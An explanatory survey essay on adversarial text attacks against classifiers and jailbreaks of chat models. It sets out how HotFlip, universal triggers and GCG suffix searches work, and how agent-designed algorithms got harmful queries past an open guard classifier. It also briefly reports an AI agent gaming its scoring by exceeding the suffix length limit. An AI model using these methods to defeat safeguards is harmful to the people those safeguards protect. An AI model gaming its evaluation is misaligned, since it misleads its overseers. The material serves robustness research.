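# What a decade of adversarial text attacks teaches about jailbreak robustness

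## What adversarial text attacks and jailbreaks are

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misjudges it, though a person would still judge it as before. In text, the alteration may be a misspelling, a synonym or an extra sentence. The model is usually a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into fixed categories such as spam and legitimate mail. A jailbreak is an input that gets a chat model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. Researchers studied adversarial text mainly from about 2014 to 2022. Since 2023, much of this work has focused on jailbreaks.

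The more alike jailbreaks and adversarial text attacks are, the more the findings on text attacks apply to jailbreaks. The similarity is easiest to see in email spam, where people attacked text classifiers for money well before anyone spoke of adversarial examples.

### From spam to reading passages

Many spam filters of the early 2000s were linear. A naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind, gives each word a weight equal to the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the sum exceeds a threshold. Words that are more common in legitimate mail have negative weights, so a spammer can keep the sales pitch unchanged and add such words until the sum falls below the threshold.

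*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary who knows everything about the classifier. A naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages in the test data when they were unaltered. It missed all 481 when the adversary could add up to 20 words to each message, and 408 when the adversary replaced words with synonyms instead. A second filter, built to anticipate this adversary, missed only 93 of the padded messages and 164 of the reworded ones, but it had to know the adversary's costs and strategy in advance. When both sides kept adapting, the game never settled. The filter stopped treating words that spammers overused as innocent, spammers dropped those words, and the words then became useful to spammers again.

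Lowd and Meek (2005) objected in *Adversarial Learning* that attackers rarely have perfect knowledge. Their spammer can only send test messages and observe which ones the filter blocks, and each change to his ideal message adds a penalty. More than half the time, their search found a disguise whose total penalty was within 17% of the minimum possible.

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured how many words a spammer must add to a message to get it past a filter. They trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages, one using naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy, which learns its weights by a different rule. A spammer who never queried the filter, and chose words by comparing their frequencies in public text and public spam, needed to add 112 words to get half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes and 149 to get it past maximum entropy. With about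 60,000 to 70,000 queries, the numbers fell to 29 and 9. The maximum entropy filter was more accurate on ordinary mail but easier to defeat with queries, so accuracy was a poor guide to resistance. Retraining on attacked messages restored both filters almost completely, at least against the same attacks. Lowd and Meek assumed and hoped that defenders could retrain faster than spammers could find new words.

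Neural networks have a similar weakness. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took an image, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network assign that label. They succeeded on every image and network they tried, with changes that were hard to see, and named the results adversarial examples. A network can withstand random noise far better than changes chosen to fool it. With noise so heavy that handwritten digits were barely readable, a network still classified 51% of them correctly, while the much smaller optimised changes reduced accuracy to zero.

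In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed the effect to small changes that add up across many inputs. Suppose a linear model has n inputs with weights of average size m, and an attacker shifts each input by a small amount ε in whichever direction hurts the model. The score then moves by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though each shift stays small. Neural networks behave linearly enough for this to work on them too. A one-step attack based on the idea made one digit classifier err on 89.4% of attacked images. Adversarial training (training the model on attacked inputs) cut the error to 17.9%.

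Text does not allow such imperceptible shifts, since changing one word can change what a sentence means. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) avoided this problem by adding a sentence to the original text and leaving the rest intact. The paper tested models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages by selecting a span of the passage. Their answers were graded by F1 score, which measures word overlap with the true answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

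The main attack, ADDSENT, has four steps. A program first alters the question, replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms and names with similar names, so that a question about ABC and domestic television becomes one about NBC and foreign television. Next, it picks a fake answer of the same grammatical type as the true one. About 50 hand-written rules then turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, in this case "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Finally, crowdworkers repair the grammar and discard any sentence that contradicts the true answer. The attack tries each remaining sentence at the end of the passage and keeps the one that produces the model's worst answer.

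Across sixteen published models, the average score fell from 75.4 to 36.4. A cruder attack, ADDANY, appended ten words with no regard for grammar, replacing them one at a time with whichever candidate most lowered the model's expected score. It lowered the average score of four models from 75.7 to 6.7, but its word strings were much more specific to the model they targeted. Strings tuned against one model cut that model's score to 4.8 and left the other three between 46 and 61.

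People did far better than the models. Their score fell from 92.6 to 89.2 when the passage included a randomly chosen ADDSENT sentence. It fell to 79.5 under the full attack, but that figure counts the worst of up to five versions of each question, so an ordinary mistake on any one version lowers it. Because people still answered mostly correctly, Jia and Liang can justifiably call the models' answers errors.

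They also tried retraining, the remedy used for spam filters. Training one model on ADDSENT-style sentences raised its score under ADDSENT from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they moved the added sentence to the start of the passage and used a different set of fake answers, the retrained model scored 39.2, hardly better than the original's 34.3. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence of a passage and a few stock answers.

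### The classifier problem

These cases all have the same form. Let f be a classifier and x an input it labels correctly. The perturbation set C(x) contains every altered version of x that the attacker may use. The attacker looks for an x′ in C(x) such that f(x′) ≠ f(x) but a person would still give x′ the same label as x.

For images, C(x) is usually the set of all images within some small distance of x. Distance works poorly for text because two edits can change the same number of words and one of them may reverse the meaning, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*. Researchers therefore defined C(x) by the kind of edit: changes to characters, changes to words, or added sentences. They had to check separately that people would still give the edited text the same label, and they disputed this check for synonym attacks such as TextFooler.

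Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under the worst change in C(x). Finding that change exactly is computationally intractable in most practical cases (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*). An attack therefore gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may find changes that a weaker one missed. A mathematical proof can give a lower bound. Attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of attacked inputs, on which an attack achieves its goal. If a classifier is right on 90% of clean inputs and an attack flips 80% of those, robust accuracy is at most 18%.

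Any such number depends on the threat model, which states what attackers want, what they know, what they may change and what resources they have. With white-box access, an attacker has the model's weights and its gradients, which indicate how each part of the input affects the output. HotFlip uses gradients to search for attacks on classifiers, and GCG does the same for chat models. With black-box access, an attacker sees only the model's outputs. ADDSENT and ADDANY are both black-box attacks, although ADDANY needs the model's probabilities as well as its answers. The spammer who sends no queries has even less access, and Schwinn and colleagues call such cases "no-box".

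### The jailbreak problem

A chat model begins as a language model trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text, much of it from the internet. At this stage it does not reliably follow instructions, and it reproduces whatever its training text contained. Developers then tune it on examples of instructions with good responses. Next, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs, and training makes the outputs they prefer more likely and those they reject less likely. The model learns to refuse during this later training, where the preferred output for a harmful request is one that declines. The result is an aligned chat model, trained to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Developers may add a guard classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks harmful ones.

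*SoK* (2026), a systematic review of jailbreak robustness, formally defines a jailbreak attack. The attacker starts with a harmful request P that the model M would normally refuse and turns it into another prompt, T(P). The attack succeeds if a judge finds that the response, M(T(P)), fulfils the malicious intent of P. The judge compares the response with P rather than T(P), because the rewriting may have made the original request unrecognizable.

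*AISA* (2026) uses a looser definition, which counts any user prompt that elicits harmful, unsafe or policy-violating content, as judged by an evaluator of the output. If a disguised request for weapon instructions produces only abusive text, the attack succeeds under the looser definition but fails under the stricter one. Attack success rates therefore depend on the definition. *TeleAI-Safety* (2025), a jailbreak benchmark, computes the rate over a fixed set of harmful instructions by checking whether each response addresses its instruction.

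Neither definition includes a perturbation set, so the attacker may send any text that the chat format allows. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) studies a setting in which users control their own messages but cannot edit the earlier conversation or the markers that the application puts around each turn. The attacker does not need stealth, because the attacker is the user. Concealment may matter again in a prompt injection, where a third party hides instructions in an email or web page that an honest user's assistant will process. Chat models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail and then succeed. Carlini and colleagues allow for this by asking whether the probability of a harmful output exceeds some small threshold.

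Attackers often have more access to one model than to another. In the threat model in *AISA*, the attacker can develop a prompt with full access to an openly available model, then send it to a target model and observe only its outputs. This approach relies on transfer, which means that an attack succeeds on a model other than the one it was developed on.

### Where the two problems part

An attack on a classifier is defined relative to an original input. Replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog changes the label, but it isn't an attack. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* to explain why image researchers limit attacks to small changes, and why jailbreak researchers have no similar limit. Dangerous instructions are harmful whatever prompt produced them, so attackers can use role play, gibberish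 or very long prompts. Researchers therefore can't compare jailbreak defences with a claim like "robust to changes of size ε". But counting every prompt that produces harmful text as a jailbreak would be too broad, because a user can paste in a harmful text and ask the model to repeat it, which reveals no new weakness.

A jailbreaker's constraints are more like a spammer's than like those of someone attacking an image classifier. A spammer doesn't mind if a message looks odd, as long as it still sells the product. Dalvi and colleagues approximated this constraint in their experiment by allowing at most 20 added words. A jailbreaker's constraint is similar but applies to the model's output, which has to be useful.

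That makes success harder to score. A program can check whether a label changed, but a chat model may refuse, comply with a wrong or vague answer, or give useful help, and people disagree about what counts as harmful. Early experiments searched the output for particular words. Carlini and colleagues, for example, counted a response as toxic if it contained a chosen offensive word. Most later work uses a judge model to decide whether the response is harmful. Rando and colleagues describe several problems with judge models. Many count any response except a refusal as a success, and an attack may fool the judge as well as the target model. A defence that filters outputs with a model much like the judge will score almost perfectly whether or not it works.

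The deepest difference, to my mind the one with the longest consequences, concerns what lies behind the defence.

An attack on a text classifier produces only a wrong label, whereas a jailbreak gets a model to use an ability it already had from pretraining. Later training only made the model less likely to use that ability. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a model can answer from its pretraining data when its safeguards fail to cover a query.

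*Jailbroken* (2023) gives two explanations for why safeguards fail. The first is competing objectives, where a prompt makes the model's training to be helpful conflict with its training to be safe. Some attacks do this by adding a harmless-looking instruction about how the answer should begin. The model tends to comply because training penalised it for refusing harmless instructions, and Carlini and colleagues found that a model that begins a harmful response usually continues it. The second is mismatched generalisation, where the model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training did not cover. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) attributes this gap to models learning their abilities from extensive data but their refusals from comparatively little.

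The hidden ability also gives attackers more options. Someone who has the weights can briefly retrain the model or delete parts of it, and damage to its other abilities doesn't matter as long as it outputs the information. The same approach would be pointless against an image classifier, since anyone can retrain one to be wrong. A model that never had the dangerous knowledge has nothing for a jailbreak to extract, but a spam filter can't be made safe in this way.

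| | Attack on a text classifier | Jailbreak of a chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A wrong label | Help that the model was trained to refuse |
| Allowed changes | Edits within C(x) that keep the human label | Any text the user can send |
| Success test | The label changes | A person or judge model finds the response harmful |
| Usual access | White-box, or black-box with many queries | Black-box, often after white-box work on another model |

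## White-box experiments that search with a model's gradients

A spammer who knows a linear filter's weights can tell from them which words to add. A neural network's weights can't be read this way, because the effect of each character or word depends on the rest of the text. But a white-box attacker can use the gradient to estimate how much each possible edit would change the output. Researchers used gradients this way in 2017 to choose misspellings that fool a news classifier, and in 2023 researchers used nearly the same calculation to find jailbreaks.

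### Scoring every character flip at once

A character-level classifier receives each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet, where the entry for the character present is 1 and the rest are 0. The classifier's loss, J, measures how badly its output fits the true label. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower J, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the text to raise it.

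Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, found a cheap way to rank the possible changes. Suppose the attacker replaces character a at position i with character b, which they call a flip. In the one-hot vector, the entry for a drops from 1 to 0 and the entry for b rises from 0 to 1. Call this change v. A first-order approximation, which treats the loss as a straight line near the current text x, gives

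J(x + v) ≈ J(x) + ∇J(x) · v

The gradient ∇J(x) has one entry for every character of the alphabet at every position in the text. Since v is −1 at a, +1 at b and zero everywhere else, the dot product reduces to a subtraction:

estimated gain = (gradient entry for b at position i) − (gradient entry for a at position i)

In a text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70, each character could become any of 69 others, which makes 200 × 69 = 13,800 possible flips. Testing them all would take 13,800 runs of the classifier. HotFlip runs the classifier forward once to get the loss and backward once to get all the gradient entries, then estimates the effect of each flip with one subtraction. If the entry is 0.2 for the current character and 0.9 for a possible replacement, the estimated increase in loss is 0.7.

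The estimate can be wrong because the gradient gives the slope at the current text, while a flip is a full jump to a different text. Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, measured the effect of this error on attacks against a classifier of toxic comments. HotFlip needed 4.6 flips on average to change the classifier's decision, compared with 56 for random flips. A slower version used gradients only to narrow the choice, then ran the classifier on many of the remaining flips to get their exact effect. It needed 3.2 flips but took more than five times as long. Gradient estimates alone therefore gave most of the reduction in flips, and exact checks reduced the number further. The later attacks in this line all combine gradients with exact checks.

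One flip is often not enough to change the model's prediction, so HotFlip uses a beam search to build longer edits. The search keeps the most promising partial edits at each stage and recomputes the gradient for each. HotFlip treats inserting or deleting a character as a series of flips, since every later character in the word moves by one place.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the attack on a classifier that sorted news items into four topics. The attack could alter up to 10% of an item's characters, provided each altered word was outside the classifier's vocabulary. In one case, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the prediction from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence. Using flips alone on the full test set, the attack succeeded 98.16% of the time. In a separate run, which also allowed insertions and deletions and required at least 50% confidence in the wrong topic,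 it changed an average of 4.18% of characters, or about eight in a 200-character item. People could still read the altered items, and their median accuracy at naming the topic fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%.

Word-level attacks were much harder, because swapping a word can easily change the correct answer too. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed a swap only if the two words had similar vector representations and the same part of speech, and they excluded very common words and other forms of the same word. Under these rules they found just 41 successful examples with one or two swaps, 2% of the reviews the classifier had labelled correctly. The rules did much to protect the classifier, and jailbreakers face no equivalent restriction, so the low word-level success rate is little reason to think chat models are robust.

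Ebrahimi and colleagues also tried adversarial training on the news classifier, which cut the attack's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32%. Error on unaltered news fell slightly too, from 8.27% to 7.65%. Training on random character changes barely helped, leaving the attack's success rate at 95.63%. They blamed the adversarially trained classifier's remaining weakness mainly on a mismatch between the training and test attacks. To save time, the weaker training attack computed one gradient and applied all the best-scoring flips at once, whereas the test attack recomputed its gradients as it went.

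### The same estimate with new objectives

HotFlip starts afresh on every text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a short string, or trigger, that causes the same error when added to any text. The attacker picks a wrong label ỹ and searches for the trigger t that minimises the average loss on that label:

minimise over t: average over inputs x of L(ỹ, f(t; x))

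Here f(t; x) is the model's output when the trigger comes before the input. The search starts with a filler such as "the the the", averages the gradient over a batch of inputs, and replaces the trigger's words with those with the best estimated loss. A beam search then compares the leading candidates by their actual loss.

The estimate is still HotFlip's, but the goal is now to lower the average loss on a label the attacker chose, instead of raising the loss on one text's true label. A word-level model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. The estimated change in loss from replacing word a with word b is (e_b − e_a) · ∇L, where e_a and e_b are the words' embeddings and ∇L is the gradient of the loss at e_a. By the chain rule, e_b · ∇L equals the one-hot gradient entry for b, so this is the same subtraction HotFlip uses.

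Wallace and colleagues reduced a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1% by placing the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" before each review. They also attacked models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Adding "nobody" before the second sentence reduced one model's accuracy from 89.49% to 0.03% on pairs where the second sentence originally followed from the first. Some of these errors are debatable because "nobody" can change what a sentence means. Adding "championship" instead reduced accuracy to 0.83%, and those errors are harder to attribute to a change in meaning.

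They then used text as the target instead of a label. They searched for a prefix that made GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, more likely to produce thirty hand-written racist statements. With this prefix, GPT-2 produced racist text in response to harmless inputs. This was not a jailbreak, because GPT-2 had no refusal training to overcome, but jailbreak researchers later used the same form of search to find tokens that make a chosen kind of output more likely.

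*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the method for a harmless purpose, to find out what language models had learned before anyone trained them for a particular task. The models filled in a missing word, so the search looked for extra tokens that made the right word more likely. At each step, the gradient gave a shortlist of tokens for one position, and the program ran the model on each and kept the best. With a prompt found this way, the model RoBERTa classified the sentiment of film reviews with 91.4% accuracy, against 85.2% with a hand-written prompt. The best prompt was gibberish, which shows that a string with no meaning to a person can bring out a real ability, as a jailbreak suffix also does.

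The best-known jailbreak of this family is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, presented as a simple extension of AutoPrompt. It leaves a harmful request intact and searches for an adversarial suffix to put after it. The search minimises a token-forcing loss, which is low when the model is likely to begin its response with a chosen target text. For a prompt x and target tokens t₁ to t_H, the loss is

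L(x) = −log p(t₁ | x) − log p(t₂ | x, t₁) − … − log p(t_H | x, t₁, …, t_{H−1})

Each p is the probability that the model produces the next target token, given the prompt and the target tokens before it. If every p were 1, the model would always begin its response with the target text, and the loss would be zero.

Zou and colleagues' target is an affirmative opening that restates the request. A request has many possible harmful answers, and a suffix tuned to produce one of them in full would be unlikely to work on other requests. If the target were a single agreeable word, a suffix could produce it by changing the subject to something harmless. Restating the request keeps the model on topic, and the attack depends on the model continuing once it has begun.

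A GCG step begins by calculating the gradient for all 20 tokens of the suffix at once. For each position, the program shortlists the 256 replacements with the largest estimated drop in loss, which gives 5,120 possible swaps. It draws 512 of these at random, runs the model on each resulting prompt to get the exact loss, and keeps the best. Over 500 steps, it evaluates 256,000 prompts. To make the suffix universal, the program sums losses and gradients over several requests and adds a new request only when the suffix works on the earlier ones.

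| Method | Goal of the search | What it changes | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | Higher loss on one text's true label | Characters or words in the text | Gradient estimate with beam search |
| Universal triggers | Lower average loss on a chosen label or output | A few tokens added to any text | Estimate, then exact loss in a beam search |
| AutoPrompt | Higher probability of correct answers | Extra tokens in a prompt | Shortlist for one position, then exact loss |
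| GCG | Higher probability of an affirmative opening | A suffix after the request | Shortlists for every position, then exact loss of a random sample |

AutoPrompt and GCG differ mainly in how many positions they consider at each step, but that difference had a large effect. Zou and colleagues used both methods to try to make Llama-2-7B-Chat, an aligned chat model from Meta, output particular harmful strings word for word. With the same number of evaluations, AutoPrompt succeeded on 3% of the strings and GCG on 57%.

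### Why search became harder on chat models

A month before GCG appeared, it was still unclear whether gradient search could jailbreak a chat model. Carlini and colleagues had tried two of the strongest existing attacks: ARCA, which generalises HotFlip and universal triggers, and GBDA, which adjusts probabilities over all tokens instead of choosing a single token. Both could add up to 30 tokens after a user's question. ARCA produced the toxic output in 84% of trials on GPT-2 and 61% on a LLaMA model set up for chat without safety training, but only 8% on Vicuna, an aligned chat model. GBDA's success rates on the same models were 16%, 10% and 1%.

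Part of the difficulty is that text is discrete. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter and follow the gradient in tiny steps, but can't move partway from one token to another.

The goal is also harder to express as a loss. Researchers would have to generate a full response to check whether it is harmful, so they optimise a proxy, usually the response's first few words. In earlier attacks on language models, the attacker also often controlled the text immediately before the output, but in a chat the application puts markers between the attacker's text and the response.

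Because of these obstacles, the low success on Vicuna could mean either that the model was robust or that the attacks were too weak to find inputs that would break it. To distinguish between these explanations, Carlini and colleagues tested the attacks on problems they had already solved. They tried up to a million short token sequences in front of each of a set of Wikipedia passages, looking for one that made GPT-2 produce a very unlikely next token. They then tested whether the attacks could make the model produce that token. A solution existed in every case, but ARCA found one in only 11.1% of cases and GBDA in 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens, ARCA solved only 30.6%.

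An attack that misses nine in ten known solutions cannot show that a model is safe. Carlini and colleagues also attacked chat models that accept images as well as text. They optimised the pixels instead of the words and got toxic output every time. They conjectured that a better text search would do the same to text-only models.

Results from GCG soon confirmed this. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, a single suffix optimised over 25 harmful requests worked on 98% of 100 new requests to Vicuna and 84% to Llama-2-7B-Chat, where the best older method reached 35%.

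GCG's published success rates on Llama-2-7B vary widely, from 23.7% to 88%, according to *Sockpuppetting* (2026). Different set-ups may explain part of this range. Zou and colleagues themselves reported 88% on this model for a universal suffix, tested on the requests used to build it, and 56% for suffixes fitted to one request at a time. Random choices within the search probably add to the variation.

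The proxy causes problems when researchers score the attack as well as when they run it. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on newer open models. On a small Qwen model, the attack worked on 93.3% of requests when any response without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but on 62.6% when GPT-4o judged whether the responses were harmful.

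When a model reasons before it answers, still more text separates the suffix from the result. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) notes that GCG was designed for models that don't reason first. An attack on a reasoning model may have to target the start of its reasoning. One model trained to reason about safety could still answer safely even after an attack had made its reasoning incoherent.

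In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues called gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable" in *The Attacker Moves Second*, and generally recommended methods that search directly over text. They also observed that expert humans routinely outperform automated attacks. The opposite is true for images, where a simple program breaks defences more reliably than any person can.

### AI agents improve the search algorithms

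*Claudini* (2026) tested whether the algorithms themselves were the problem. It gave AI agents, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a library of 33 published attack methods with their results, and a script that scored new methods under a fixed computing budget. The agents wrote programs that search for jailbreaks, rather than writing the jailbreaks themselves. An agent would propose an algorithm, code it, run it, study the result and try again, for a hundred or more rounds.

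The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight guard classifier from OpenAI that reasons about a message before ruling it safe or unsafe. The goal was to find a 30-token suffix that would make the classifier skip its reasoning and pass a harmful message as safe. Agents developed their algorithms on a single harmful query, and the researchers then tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best published method got 19 of the 40 (48%) past the classifier, while the best algorithms from two independent agent runs got 30 (75%) and 32 (80%) past it.

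In the second test, the agents designed algorithms for a task with no harmful content, which was to make three ordinary open models output random sequences of tokens. Random targets have no meaning to exploit, so progress has to come from better optimisation. The researchers then tested the algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model from a different family that Meta trained to ignore instructions hidden in untrusted text. The attack tried to make it output one fixed word instead of answering the user. The best agent-designed algorithms succeeded in all 50 cases, compared with 82% for the best published method after automatic tuning. Nasr and colleagues had already bypassed a version of this defence by other means, so it is more surprising that an algorithm developed on unrelated models succeeded than that the defence failed.

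Most of the improvement came from combining parts of published methods and tuning their settings. One of the strongest algorithms merged two variants of an older attack, added a trick from another, and then went through 46 versions that differed only in their settings. The few new ideas were mostly ways to escape when a search gets stuck. The agents did much worse without the library. Claude's best loss on the random-token task was 2.12 when it started from GCG alone and 0.12 when it had all 33 methods. Some of the apparent progress was spurious. In one run, Claude ran out of real improvements and began to exploit the scoring, for instance by lengthening the suffix beyond the limit. This lowered the loss on the training query but didn't help on the held-out ones.

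In a side experiment, *Claudini* compares the older methods on the random-token task with equal compute. Averaged over five models, the loss was 9.24 for AutoPrompt, 8.23 for universal triggers, 4.43 for GCG and 3.26 for GCG with tuned settings. The best agent-designed algorithms reached 1.85. But on Llama-2-7B, tuned GCG reached a loss of 3.05, better than any of the agents' algorithms, so no single optimiser is yet best for every model.

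For attackers who have the weights, this largely overturns the view that automated text search is weak. Much of the weakness that Carlini and colleagues found, and that Nasr and colleagues still saw in 2025, lay in the particular algorithms, and a few days of machine-led tinkering with known parts removed a good deal of it. *Pair-Aware Optimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reached a compatible result with an attack designed by hand. Against AI agents, combining gradient search with a search that uses only the model's outputs worked better than either alone, although the order of the two mattered substantially.

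GCG's failure against a new defence is therefore weak evidence that the defence is robust. But *Claudini* did not compare its algorithms with expert human attackers, and both of its tests had a fixed target output, a safe verdict in one and a single word in the other. Detailed and correct dangerous help from a chat model is harder to write as a target, and better optimisers do not solve that problem.

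### Model size, attack compute and adversarial training

Several recent results suggest that larger models resist suffix searches better. In Tan and colleagues' tests, GCG's success rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 62.6% on a model with half a billion parameters, 39.9% on one with a billion, and 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) reports a similar decline across Google's Gemma 3 models for a faster variant of GCG, which had negligible success at 12 billion parameters.

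Neither result isolates the effect of size. Tan and colleagues' three models came from three different developers, and their search used 200 steps of 100 evaluations, less than a tenth of Zou and colleagues' budget. A weak search may be more likely to fail on a large model. *Claudini* gives some reason to suspect this. Its best algorithm succeeded on 92% of attempts against the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign and on all attempts against the 70-billion-parameter version, where it had ten times the computing budget.

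Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied size more systematically. They built classifiers from ten Pythia models, ranging from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and several Qwen2.5 models. The tasks included detecting spam, judging film reviews and identifying the more harmless of two chat responses. The main attack was GCG with a separate 10-token suffix for each input. An attack succeeded if it changed a correct label to a wrong one, so the experiments avoided the problems of scoring jailbreaks.

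Without adversarial training, larger classifiers resisted attacks better on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one about fifty times smaller. When Howe and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5 chat models with harmful requests, larger models resisted consistently better. They think this is because the chat models had safety training and the classifiers did not.

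Attack compute had a steadier effect than model size. Success rates rose smoothly as the attacker ran more iterations, across models and attacks, including on models with adversarial training. A success rate measured with one amount of compute is therefore lower than the attacker could reach with more. Each attack did take more compute on larger models, because every evaluation involves running the model.

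Adversarial training worked much better for Howe and colleagues than it had for HotFlip. In each round, they attacked the current version of the classifier, added the successful and unsuccessful attacks to a pool, and trained on a mixture of attacked and clean examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds took it below 5%. The protection also held when they ran the same attack for longer than in training. Much of the difference between the two results is probably because Ebrahimi and colleagues had trained on a faster approximation of the attack they later tested. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation overall because each round took much more.

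The protection depended partly on where the attack string appeared. Howe and colleagues trained the classifiers against strings at the end of the input, then tested them with the string in other positions. When it sat 90% of the way through, larger models kept most of their robustness and smaller ones kept less. When it came at the start, no model was reliably protected. Jia and Liang's retrained reading model, a thousand times smaller and trained against a far weaker attack, had failed in the same way eight years earlier.

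Howe and colleagues also measured how much more compute an attacker needs to maintain a 2% success rate on spam when the defender doubles the compute used for adversarial training. For every model size, the attacker needed less than double, so the attacker gains if both sides double their compute. As models grew, however, the compute the attacker needed rose relative to the defender's. If that trend continued, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more compute than defending it. This is an extrapolation from classifiers, with one attack and one defence, and better search algorithms of the kind in *Claudini* would reduce the compute an attacker needs.

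### What attacks on open weights show about closed systems

A successful white-box attack proves that some inputs make a particular model fail. The attacker needs gradients to find such an input, but anyone can then send it because it is ordinary text. Withholding a model's weights therefore makes these inputs harder to find but doesn't remove them. A company that keeps its weights private can still run gradient attacks on its own model, and has good reason to, because outsiders who can test only the model's outputs will tend to underestimate how badly it can fail.

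The success rate itself is much weaker evidence about closed systems. An 80% rate against an open guard classifier measures how often attacks succeed with full access to that classifier's gradients, which every algorithm the agents developed in *Claudini* needs. A deployed service may also combine a guard with a chat model, so the same prompt would have to get past the guard and still draw harmful help from the chat model. Zou and colleagues did find that suffixes built on open models worked on some closed chat systems of 2023, though success varied widely between systems.

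Gil and colleagues had already measured a similar drop in success when they transferred attacks from one text classifier to another. They trained their own toxicity classifier on comments released by Alphabet, Google's parent company, and ran HotFlip on it to collect thousands of successful edits. They used these edits to train a second network to predict the next useful edit directly, which made attacks 19 to 39 times faster. They then altered 136 toxic comments until their own classifier no longer classified them as toxic, and sent the results to Google's Perspective, a commercial toxicity filter whose model they could not inspect. Perspective's label changed for 42% of them, including comments that moved only from "toxic" to "uncertain".

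## Black-box experiments with misspellings and altered characters

In February 2017, soon after Google launched Perspective and two years before Gil and colleagues sent it their machine-made edits, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) fooled it by hand. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, they took nine abusive phrases from the service's demonstration page and retyped them with small errors in the insults. The phrases' toxicity scores fell from between 79% and 91% to between 2% and 20%. Adding a full stop inside "stupid" lowered one phrase's score from 86% to 2%, and swapping two letters of the same word lowered another's from 89% to 17%. An error that worked in one phrase usually worked in others, so an attacker could build a dictionary of such errors.

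Nine hand-picked phrases are not enough to estimate a success rate, but a second test helps explain the result. Hosseini and colleagues added "not" to the same phrases, which reversed most of the insults, and Perspective's scores stayed between 65% and 84%. The scores evidently depended much more on particular words than on what a phrase meant. An attacker could therefore keep the model from detecting an insult by disguising those words in a way that people could still read.

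### How one wrong letter hides a word

A program called a tokeniser cuts text into tokens and looks each one up in a fixed list, where every entry has its own embedding. The model receives these embeddings, not the shapes of the letters. In older word-level models, all words outside the list share a single "unknown" entry. If "terrible" is missing a letter, the classifier receives "unknown" and loses what may have been its best evidence that a review is negative. Most newer models split rare words into pieces, so they seldom receive an unknown token. But a misspelling still produces different pieces, whose embeddings the model learned mainly from other words.

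Random typos almost never turn into real words. In *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) point out that there are about 8 billion possible strings of seven letters, while a model's dictionary often has no more than 50,000 words. Their attack, DeepWordBug, exploits this by misspelling the words that most affect the classifier's output. It first scores each word by how much the output changes without it, for instance after replacing it with "unknown", then swaps, replaces, deletes or inserts letters in the top-scoring words. Unlike HotFlip, it needs only the classifier's output scores, and the number of queries grows in proportion to the length of the text.

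Gao and colleagues allowed up to 30 character edits per text and tested the attack on eight datasets. On average, a word-level classifier lost 68% of its original accuracy and a character-level one lost 48%. On spam, the word-level classifier's accuracy fell from 96.4% to 25.8%. The kind of typo made little difference, as one would expect if nearly all typos lead to the same unknown token. The choice of which words to misspell mattered a great deal. With the same number of typos in random words, the two classifiers lost only 7% and 11% of their accuracy.

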